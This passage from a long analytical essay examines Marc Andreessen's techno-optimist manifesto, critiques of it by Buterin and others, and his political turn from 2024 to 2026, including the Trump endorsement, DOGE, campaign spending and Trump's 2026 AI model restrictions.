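Housing fits this account well, because local rules in expensive cities stop people from building. Education fits less well, because work such as teaching grows more expensive even without new rules, as the economist William Baumol pointed out in the 1960s. A teacher can't easily teach ten times as many pupils, but schools have to raise her pay as wages rise elsewhere.

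Andreessen's favourite example is nuclear power, and he gets some details wrong. He says that Nixon created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but Gerald Ford signed the law that created it. He also says that the commission approved no new plant for 40 years, but the gap lasted 34 years, from 1978 to 2012. Rising costs and slower growth in demand also led utilities to cancel reactors. He is right, though, that losing those reactors did harm, because power companies burned coal and gas instead, and the smoke killed people.

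He uses the same reasoning to defend the word "murder". He says millions of people die from burning wood indoors because they lack modern energy, and nobody in a rich country sees it happen. He considers deaths from delays to medical AI "every bit as severe" as shootings. The World Health Organization estimates that household smoke kills around three million people a year. But most of those households lack electricity and clean fuel because they and their governments are poor. American reactor rules have little to do with it, so the example supports the case for growth much more strongly than the case against regulators.

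Chilson defends the manifesto by pointing out that over two centuries of rapid technological change, lifespans have lengthened, child mortality has fallen and wealth has grown enormously. He divides the public into "Up Wing" optimists and "Down Wing" pessimists, terms from the 1970s that Pethokoukis has revived, and he thinks Down Wingers dominate American universities. To the complaint that Andreessen asserts more than he argues, Chilson replies that a manifesto exists "to sort the sheep from the goats", not to persuade. But Andreessen promises to explain to his opponents why their fears are unwarranted, which requires arguments.

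Chilson also counts the hostile reviews as a success, because the essay "triggers all the right people". By that test, even a sound objection would count in Andreessen's favour. Drezner replied drily that Chilson had attributed Drezner's scepticism to his being "a paid-up member of the intelligentsia".

Chilson and Pethokoukis both argue that growth is good, which Meyer accepts too, but spend little time on who should decide how a society uses new technology.

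### Buterin's alternative

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, addressed the question of control in November 2023 in *My techno-optimism*, an essay that Fortune (2023) described as a 10,000-word response to Andreessen. Buterin agrees with much of the manifesto. He thinks that technology has done far more good than harm, that delaying it is very harmful and that American drug regulators are too cautious.

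Buterin disagrees with Andreessen about whether people need to direct technological progress. He points out that the ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol and restricted the chemicals that were destroying it. Solar panels became cheap because people worried about the climate for decades and paid for research. In both cases people chose a goal and worked towards it together, and he denies that any techno-capital machine would have achieved the same results by itself.

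Buterin worries more about AI than about other technologies. He takes the risk of extinction seriously, but he also fears that AI will remove a limit on tyranny. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and clerks, who can refuse orders or carry them out badly. Automated weapons and surveillance would end that need. In 2023 OpenAI served more than 100 million customers with about 500 employees, and Buterin fears that AI would let an elite of the same size, or a board of five, control a country.

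Buterin proposes "d/acc", in which the d stands for defensive, decentralised and differential. Developers would focus on technology that makes people harder to attack, such as vaccines, air filtering and secure software. He doesn't think governments should take charge of AI, because that would also concentrate power. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) added "democratic" to the name, arguing that small and free communities can survive next to powerful ones when defence is easy, but that when attack is easy, he expects a period of war that ends in "rule by the strongest".

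According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, both people who want to speed up AI and their opponents praised Buterin's 2023 essay. An obvious difficulty with his proposal is that many tools can be used for both defence and attack. An AI system that finds flaws in software helps engineers repair them but also helps thieves exploit them. Still, Buterin shows that someone can share Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology and treat concentrated power as a central danger.

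O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, but they take the opposite view of growth and want rich countries to stop pursuing it as a goal. Their main concern about effective accelerationism is "the blind faith in markets to guide technological development", and they propose governing AI as a shared resource. Few economists would accept their view of growth, but their objection to letting markets direct technology doesn't depend on it, since Buterin wants growth and also objects.

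### Two studies of the language

Scholars have since tried to examine the manifesto more systematically. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, compared 14 texts by seven AI executives and investors, two from each. The "doctrine" of the title is an excessive trust in technology's power to solve social problems. He labelled sentences that express or contradict this trust, along with responses to concerns about AI. He gave some labels double weight and adjusted for length, which produced a score P for the doctrine and a score A against it. From these he calculated

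adherence = P − A

balance = min(P, A) / (P + A)

A text with P = 10 and A = 5 has an adherence of 5 and a balance of one third. Balance runs from 0, for a completely one-sided text, to 0.5.

Both of Andreessen's texts, the manifesto and *Why AI Will Save the World*, were found to be extreme examples of one-sided advocacy. The manifesto also contained the most dismissals of other people's concerns. The executives differed widely, and a 2023 text by Dario Amodei of Anthropic was almost as one-sided in the other direction.

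Pérez-Urbina says the manifesto was the only one of the 14 to acknowledge no concerns. That is slightly overstated, since Andreessen concedes that machines take some choices away from people. The scoring also raises P as much for a reasoned rebuttal of a concern as for changing the subject, so a writer who argues carefully against a fear looks more doctrinaire than one who never mentions it.

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) closely compared the manifesto with two other texts. One was from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, and the other was from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which campaigns against present harms such as discrimination. They asked what future each text describes, whom it favours, what part science plays and how much people can change.

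They found a kind of determinism in all three, because each author presents the future as fixed unless society adopts that author's remedy. This stretches the word, since a claim of that kind is a conditional forecast, like a doctor's warning that an infection will kill an untreated patient. Most warnings about AI have the same form. Their finding about authority is more useful. They conclude that Andreessen puts market forces and the freedom of entrepreneurs above collective oversight.

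Neither method can establish what Andreessen intended. An analyst can count his dismissals and list the institutions he leaves out, but the manifesto could have been written by a man who thought voters should have no say over AI or by one who took their say for granted and wanted to rally his own industry. Pérez-Urbina warns that his scores don't measure beliefs, because authors write differently for different audiences. Oldenburg and Papyshev likewise worked from a single text by Andreessen, in which he doesn't say whether he would accept a vote to slow AI down.

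## Andreessen's political turn, 2024 to 2026

On 5 July 2024, nine months after the manifesto, Andreessen set out what he wanted from government in a short essay with Horowitz on behalf of startups, which they call Little Tech to distinguish them from large established companies. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the biggest threat to startups. They accused regulators of using investigations and threats to hobble the blockchain industry and of preparing to treat AI the same way. They also complained that officials pressed banks to drop certain founders, stopped large companies from buying startups and favoured big defence contractors.

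Andreessen allows government a larger role here than he did in the manifesto. He and Horowitz credit American success partly to universities, government laboratories and public money for research, and ask for more skilled immigration. They promise to support politicians who help startups and oppose those who don't, "regardless of party and regardless of their positions on other issues".

Dave Karpf, who studies digital politics at George Washington University, replied within a week in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (2024). He argued that a16z simply wants whatever raises the value of its investments. It owns crypto and AI companies, so it wants light rules for both, but it also wants the government as a customer. His best example is acquisitions. A startup that Google buys no longer competes with Google, yet Andreessen and Horowitz want such sales allowed because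 they are one of the main ways investors get their money back.

Karpf is right that the agenda closely fits the firm's portfolio, but that doesn't make the policies bad. Skilled immigration, for example, would help many people who own no shares in startups. He goes too far when he adds that many venture capitalists "would much prefer autocracy to accountability". His evidence is their dislike of Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, but people can dislike a regulator without wanting autocracy.

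### The endorsement of Trump

Eleven days after the essay, Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump in a 90-minute podcast. They had eaten dinner with him at his New Jersey golf club about ten days earlier. Their main reasons were taxes, AI and cryptocurrency, according to Hetzner's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*.

Andreessen called President Joe Biden's proposed tax on unrealized gains "the final straw". It would have required people worth more than $100 million to pay at least 25% a year on their income, counting gains on assets they had not sold. A founder's wealth is mostly shares in a private company. If a new valuation raised her stake by $200 million, she could owe about $50 million in cash and might have to sell part of the company to pay it. Andreessen predicted that people would stop founding startups and that venture capital would end. The cash problem is real, but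 the Treasury's proposal let people who held more than 80% of their wealth in hard-to-sell assets postpone the tax on those assets, in return for an extra charge later. Congress never passed the proposal.

The two men accused the Securities and Exchange Commission of suing crypto companies one by one instead of writing clear rules. Regulators had good reason to be suspicious after the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in 2022 and a jury convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. But a company may reasonably ask to know the rules before the government sues it. Some Democrats also thought Biden was too strict. Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, backed a bill to make it easier for banks to hold customers' crypto, but Biden vetoed it.

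Andreessen complained that Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI would create "an OPEC of AI", a cartel of a few large companies. The order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but not to get permission before releasing a model.

Andreessen also said White House officials had told him that the government classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era and could do the same to any area of mathematics that was taking AI in a bad direction. He said he was repeating their remark verbatim, and that he could not tolerate the thought of linear algebra as a state secret.

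The story rests on his and Horowitz's word. TechCrunch (2024) pointed out that others at such meetings might remember them differently, and that Biden's public measures were much milder. Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden on AI, discussed Andreessen's criticism with the journalist Ezra Klein in *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*. Buchanan replied that a government should understand what it is doing before it acts. This defends the administration's general approach but does not explain the remark about mathematics.

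Sam Altman of OpenAI rejected Andreessen's related claim that officials planned to leave AI to two or three big companies and "wrap them in a government cocoon", as quoted in MRC Free Speech America's *Trump AI Czar Sacks Blasts Biden Ties* (2026). Altman had attended meetings with the administration and heard "never anything like that", according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. He had a motive to deny the claim, since OpenAI would have been one of the protected companies, but he was hardly defending Biden's staff, whose competence he doubted in the same answer.

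Part of the alleged remark is historically accurate. Since 1946, American law has treated the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it. But physicists went on publishing most of nuclear physics, and no government could make linear algebra secret now, because undergraduates all over the world study it. An official may well have made a foolish boast, but that would be poor evidence of a plan.

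None of the three reasons dealt with Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election. Hetzner counted Andreessen and Horowitz among the wealthy technologists willing to look past it, and they had already committed themselves to that by promising to disregard politicians' positions on other issues. They didn't necessarily approve of what Trump did, but they treated a president's willingness to accept defeat as something an investor could set aside, even though voters can't remove a bad government that refuses to leave office.

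### The broken deal

After the election, Andreessen explained himself at greater length in an interview with Peter Robinson for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford. He described an unspoken bargain he calls "the Deal". An entrepreneur built a company, created jobs, grew rich and gave the money away. In return, the press admired him, and the government left him alone or even took his side in disputes abroad. Hoover dates the recording 9 January 2024, but this must be a slip for 2025, since Robinson calls Trump the president-elect.

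Andreessen says the Deal began to fail in 2013. By his account, the Iraq war, the financial crisis and the Occupy Wall Street protests had radicalised students, who then took jobs at technology companies and won over older colleagues. In *How Democrats Drove Silicon Valley Into Trump’s Arms*, his January 2025 conversation with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, he said that the typical Harvard recruit wanted a promotion in 2006 but thought capitalism was evil by 2013. Employees pressed social media companies to remove hate speech and misinformation. Andreessen, who sat on Facebook's board, heard executives insist that both terms would be easy to define, and he believes the rules gradually became political censorship.

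When a few companies decide what millions of people may say about politics, that is a serious matter for a democracy, whoever is president. The rest of Andreessen's grievance is weaker. Nobody promised entrepreneurs admiration, and employees who argue with their bosses are using a freedom that he defends elsewhere. The dates also suggest that activism alone didn't change his vote. He supported Clinton three years after he says the trouble started, and he told Robinson that he began to wonder what was going on only in 2018 or 2019. Biden's policies on crypto, AI and taxes came later and affected his firm directly.

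### Presidents, agencies and Congress

In the Hoover interview, Andreessen also gave his fullest account of how Washington should work. He was then helping the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting effort Trump had given to Elon Musk and Vivek Ramaswamy. Andreessen called himself an "unpaid intern" and said he didn't speak for DOGE. Robinson said Andreessen had spent half his time since the election at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home.

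Andreessen began with a 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' own readings of unclear laws. He argued that the president might therefore have a duty to drop regulations that Congress never clearly authorised. He then questioned independent agencies, whose heads a president can't freely dismiss, saying of the Constitution that "there is no provision in there" for them. He said even the legality of the Federal Reserve "has always been a very interesting question".

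At this point Andreessen quoted Yarvin, whom he called a friend and whose software company, Tlon, a16z had backed. Yarvin says that Franklin Roosevelt ran a personal monarchy, and that Americans now live under what it has become 80 years later, without him. Andreessen used the quote to argue that the bureaucracy Roosevelt built has kept growing on its own.

He also raised impoundment, a president's refusal to spend money that Congress has approved. Congress restricted the practice in 1974, after Richard Nixon had used it heavily. Andreessen said that the Constitution contains no such restriction and that the Supreme Court might do well to look at the question. When Robinson suggested that all this amounted to a renewal of democracy, Andreessen replied, "Yes, 100%, clearly."

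Andreessen wants officials to obey a president whom voters chose, and he expects that president to need public support to get his way with Congress. He was not rejecting elections, unlike Yarvin, who wants a chief executive whom residents can't vote out. A democrat can fairly attack an agency that nobody can vote out, and politicians of both parties have attacked independent agencies for decades.

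His constitutional argument is much weaker. The Constitution doesn't mention an air force either. It lets Congress create offices by law, and Congress set up the Interstate Commerce Commission, usually counted as the first independent agency, in 1887. The Constitution also allows money to leave the Treasury only when Congress has appropriated it, and requires the president to execute the laws faithfully.

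Critics see a threat here because members of Congress win elections too. Suppose Congress votes $10 billion for medical research, the president vetoes it, and two-thirds of both houses override him. If he can then refuse to spend the money, no majority, however large, can make him. That would take power from one elected branch and give it to another. Some agencies are independent for a similar reason. A president who controlled the Federal Reserve could cut interest rates just before an election, and the inflation would come afterwards.

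In 2025 Trump's administration shut down the US Agency for International Development, which Congress had funded. That September, the Supreme Court let the administration withhold $4 billion in foreign aid while a lawsuit continued. The decisions to close the agency and withhold the aid were Trump's, and Andreessen was only an adviser. But Scott Kupor, a partner at Andreessen's firm, became head of the federal personnel office. In November 2025 Kupor said that DOGE no longer existed as a central body.

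### Burnham and oligarchy

Andreessen was first interested in James Burnham for his theory of companies. In February 2023, eight months before the manifesto, Patel asked him in the interview *Marc Andreessen* whether venture capitalists belong to the "managerial elite" that Burnham described in the 1940s. Burnham distinguished firms whose owners run them, as Henry Ford did, from firms with scattered shareholders that professional managers run. Andreessen thinks managers are good at running large organisations but rarely build anything new, because they care most about keeping their jobs. He said managers run 99% of the economy and saw venture capital as a way to preserve the other 1%.

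By December 2024 Andreessen was applying Burnham's ideas to government. In The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, he told Bari Weiss about the "iron law of oligarchy", a phrase that Burnham took from the sociologist Robert Michels. Under this law, a minority ends up ruling every society because only a small group can organise. "Democracy is never actually a thing," Andreessen said. He called the United States an oligarchy and the idea that people vote their elites in and out "just a myth". He answered "Both" when Weiss asked whether he was a turncoat or had joined a new oligarchy.

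Much of this is ordinary political science. Few voters write laws, and organised groups get more from governments than unorganised ones. But elections can still decide which elite governs. Andreessen was telling Weiss that it was morning in America a month after voters had removed the party in power. If voting elites out is a myth, it is hard to see why he was celebrating, or why he had spent at least $4.5 million on groups supporting Trump.

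Burnham drew a different lesson from the theory, arguing in *The Machiavellians* (1943) that people remain free only where an opposition can criticise the rulers in public and other forces in society can check them. On that view, the more firmly someone believes that a few will always rule, the more he should value officials whom a president can't dismiss and Congress's control of spending. Andreessen told Weiss that a ruling elite may or may not have the people's interests at heart, but his proposals to Robinson would leave people with fewer defences against an elite that doesn't.

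### The leaked messages

In July 2025 the *Washington Post* reported on messages Andreessen had sent to a private group chat. He called Stanford and MIT "mainly political lobbying operations fighting American innovation". He also wrote that diversity programmes and immigration together had cut off most children of Trump voters from "any realistic prospect of access to higher education and corporate America".

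Adam Gurri, in *Marc Andreessen Is a Traitor* (2025), called some of the messages shockingly racist and accused Andreessen of turning on the system that made him rich. He pointed to Mosaic, the internet's defence-funded origins, and Abhay Bhushan, a student from India who wrote the internet's standard for transferring files while at MIT.

Andreessen doesn't dispute this history. In the Hoover interview, he praised Al Gore for sponsoring the law that funded the early network and supercomputing centres like the one where Andreessen worked, and called them "the preconditions for everything that followed". He would answer Gurri that the universities changed and broke the partnership by discriminating against people like himself.

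A person can believe that some admissions policies are unfair without hating anyone, and the quoted messages are about policy, unlike Land's writing on inherited differences between races. But the claim about Trump voters' children is badly exaggerated. Foreign students make up only about 6% of enrolment at American colleges, and most colleges admit most applicants. The messages also fit poorly with the Little Tech Agenda, in which Andreessen had called a year earlier for more foreign graduates to stay and start companies. His contempt for universities doesn't amount to opposing elections, but it makes his public praise of the country's research system harder to accept as sincere.

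### Money in elections

By July 2024 a16z had given nearly $50 million to political action committees, according to Karpf, most of it to the crypto industry's Fairshake. Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a California congresswoman running for the Senate, who finished third in an all-party primary from which only the top two advance. It also spent $2 million against the New York congressman Jamaal Bowman, who lost his Democratic primary, though pro-Israel groups spent far more against him. In the general election Fairshake spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who also lost.

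The sums have grown since. Common Dreams, a left-wing news site, put spending by the firm and its founders on the 2026 midterm cycle at $115 million. a16z also funds Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes AI regulation. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote a state AI safety law, was among the candidates targeted with super PAC money. StationLM's *The Ezra Klein Show* puts the amount at more than $2.5 million.

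Andreessen and Horowitz justify their spending by saying that big companies already have lobbyists in Washington and startups don't. That is a reasonable case for startups having a voice, but a firm that can spend $115 million is no longer small. Andreessen also jokes that the left stopped worrying about money in politics after Hillary Clinton outspent Trump three to one and lost. The ratio was nearer two to one, and a presidential race is a poor test of money's influence because almost every voter already has an opinion of both candidates. Money probably matters more in a primary, where few people vote and many know little about the candidates.

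People who spend this way accept that voters decide who governs. The objection is that their influence is so unequal and that voters learn so little about its purpose. Fairshake's advertisements against Porter, for example, didn't mention cryptocurrency.

### Trump's controls on AI

In 2026 Trump began to restrict AI models more severely than Biden had. In early June he signed an order for a federal review of advanced models before their release. The review was officially voluntary, but Semafor reported that companies were to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release and that the White House would keep the details of its framework private.

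On 12 June the government put export controls on Anthropic's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, barring all foreign nationals from using them, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign, so it shut both models down for everyone. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) reported suspicions that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos 5. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) traced the dispute to Amazon's warning about a way around the models' safeguards, which security experts later disputed. The models came back after 20 days. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the talks (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks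 with U.S*).

The technology writer Mike Masnick wrote about these policies, and about pressure on Meta to let officials vet its models, in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* on 29 June. Andreessen and Horowitz had backed Trump because they feared that Biden would control powerful AI and choose the winners. Masnick wrote that Trump was now doing this, and he could find no public sign that either man regretted backing him. He concluded that they had wanted access all along. In the 2024 podcast they complained that Biden would not meet them and that the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission had ignored at least half a dozen requests, and they talked warmly of dinner with Trump. Masnick also quotes the investor Jason Calacanis, who said that businessmen turned against Biden because he "didn't return their calls". 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration.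 They Got a Decel President Instead* makes a similar complaint about effective accelerationists.

Masnick's explanation is possible, but their silence can be explained without it. Trump repealed Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, and within weeks his regulators dropped their case against Coinbase, in which a16z had invested. The tax on unsold assets was no longer a prospect either. An investor who cared only about policy could still prefer Trump after the events of June. By their own account, the two men had also met Biden's chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary, so his White House had not shut them out. Calacanis was speaking about businessmen in general, and Masnick's description of the whole arrangement as fascism goes far beyond the evidence.

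Horowitz had also left room for regulation in the 2024 endorsement podcast: "When things start happening that do need regulation, then we should regulate them." A model that is unusually good at finding security flaws might qualify. GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* reported that officials also planned to review only closed models, whose makers keep the underlying code private. That would exempt the open models on which many startups build.

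This defence justifies the decision to regulate better than it justifies the method. Late in 2024 Andreessen told the podcaster Joe Rogan that officials had been pushing banks to close the accounts of lawful businesses. He was angry that the victims had no recourse. The Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring* quotes him as saying, "There's no court. There's no decision process. There's no appeal." He gave this as one of his reasons for supporting Trump. Anthropic lost two products overnight under standards that the government had not published, and 17 days later Masnick was still waiting for Andreessen to object.
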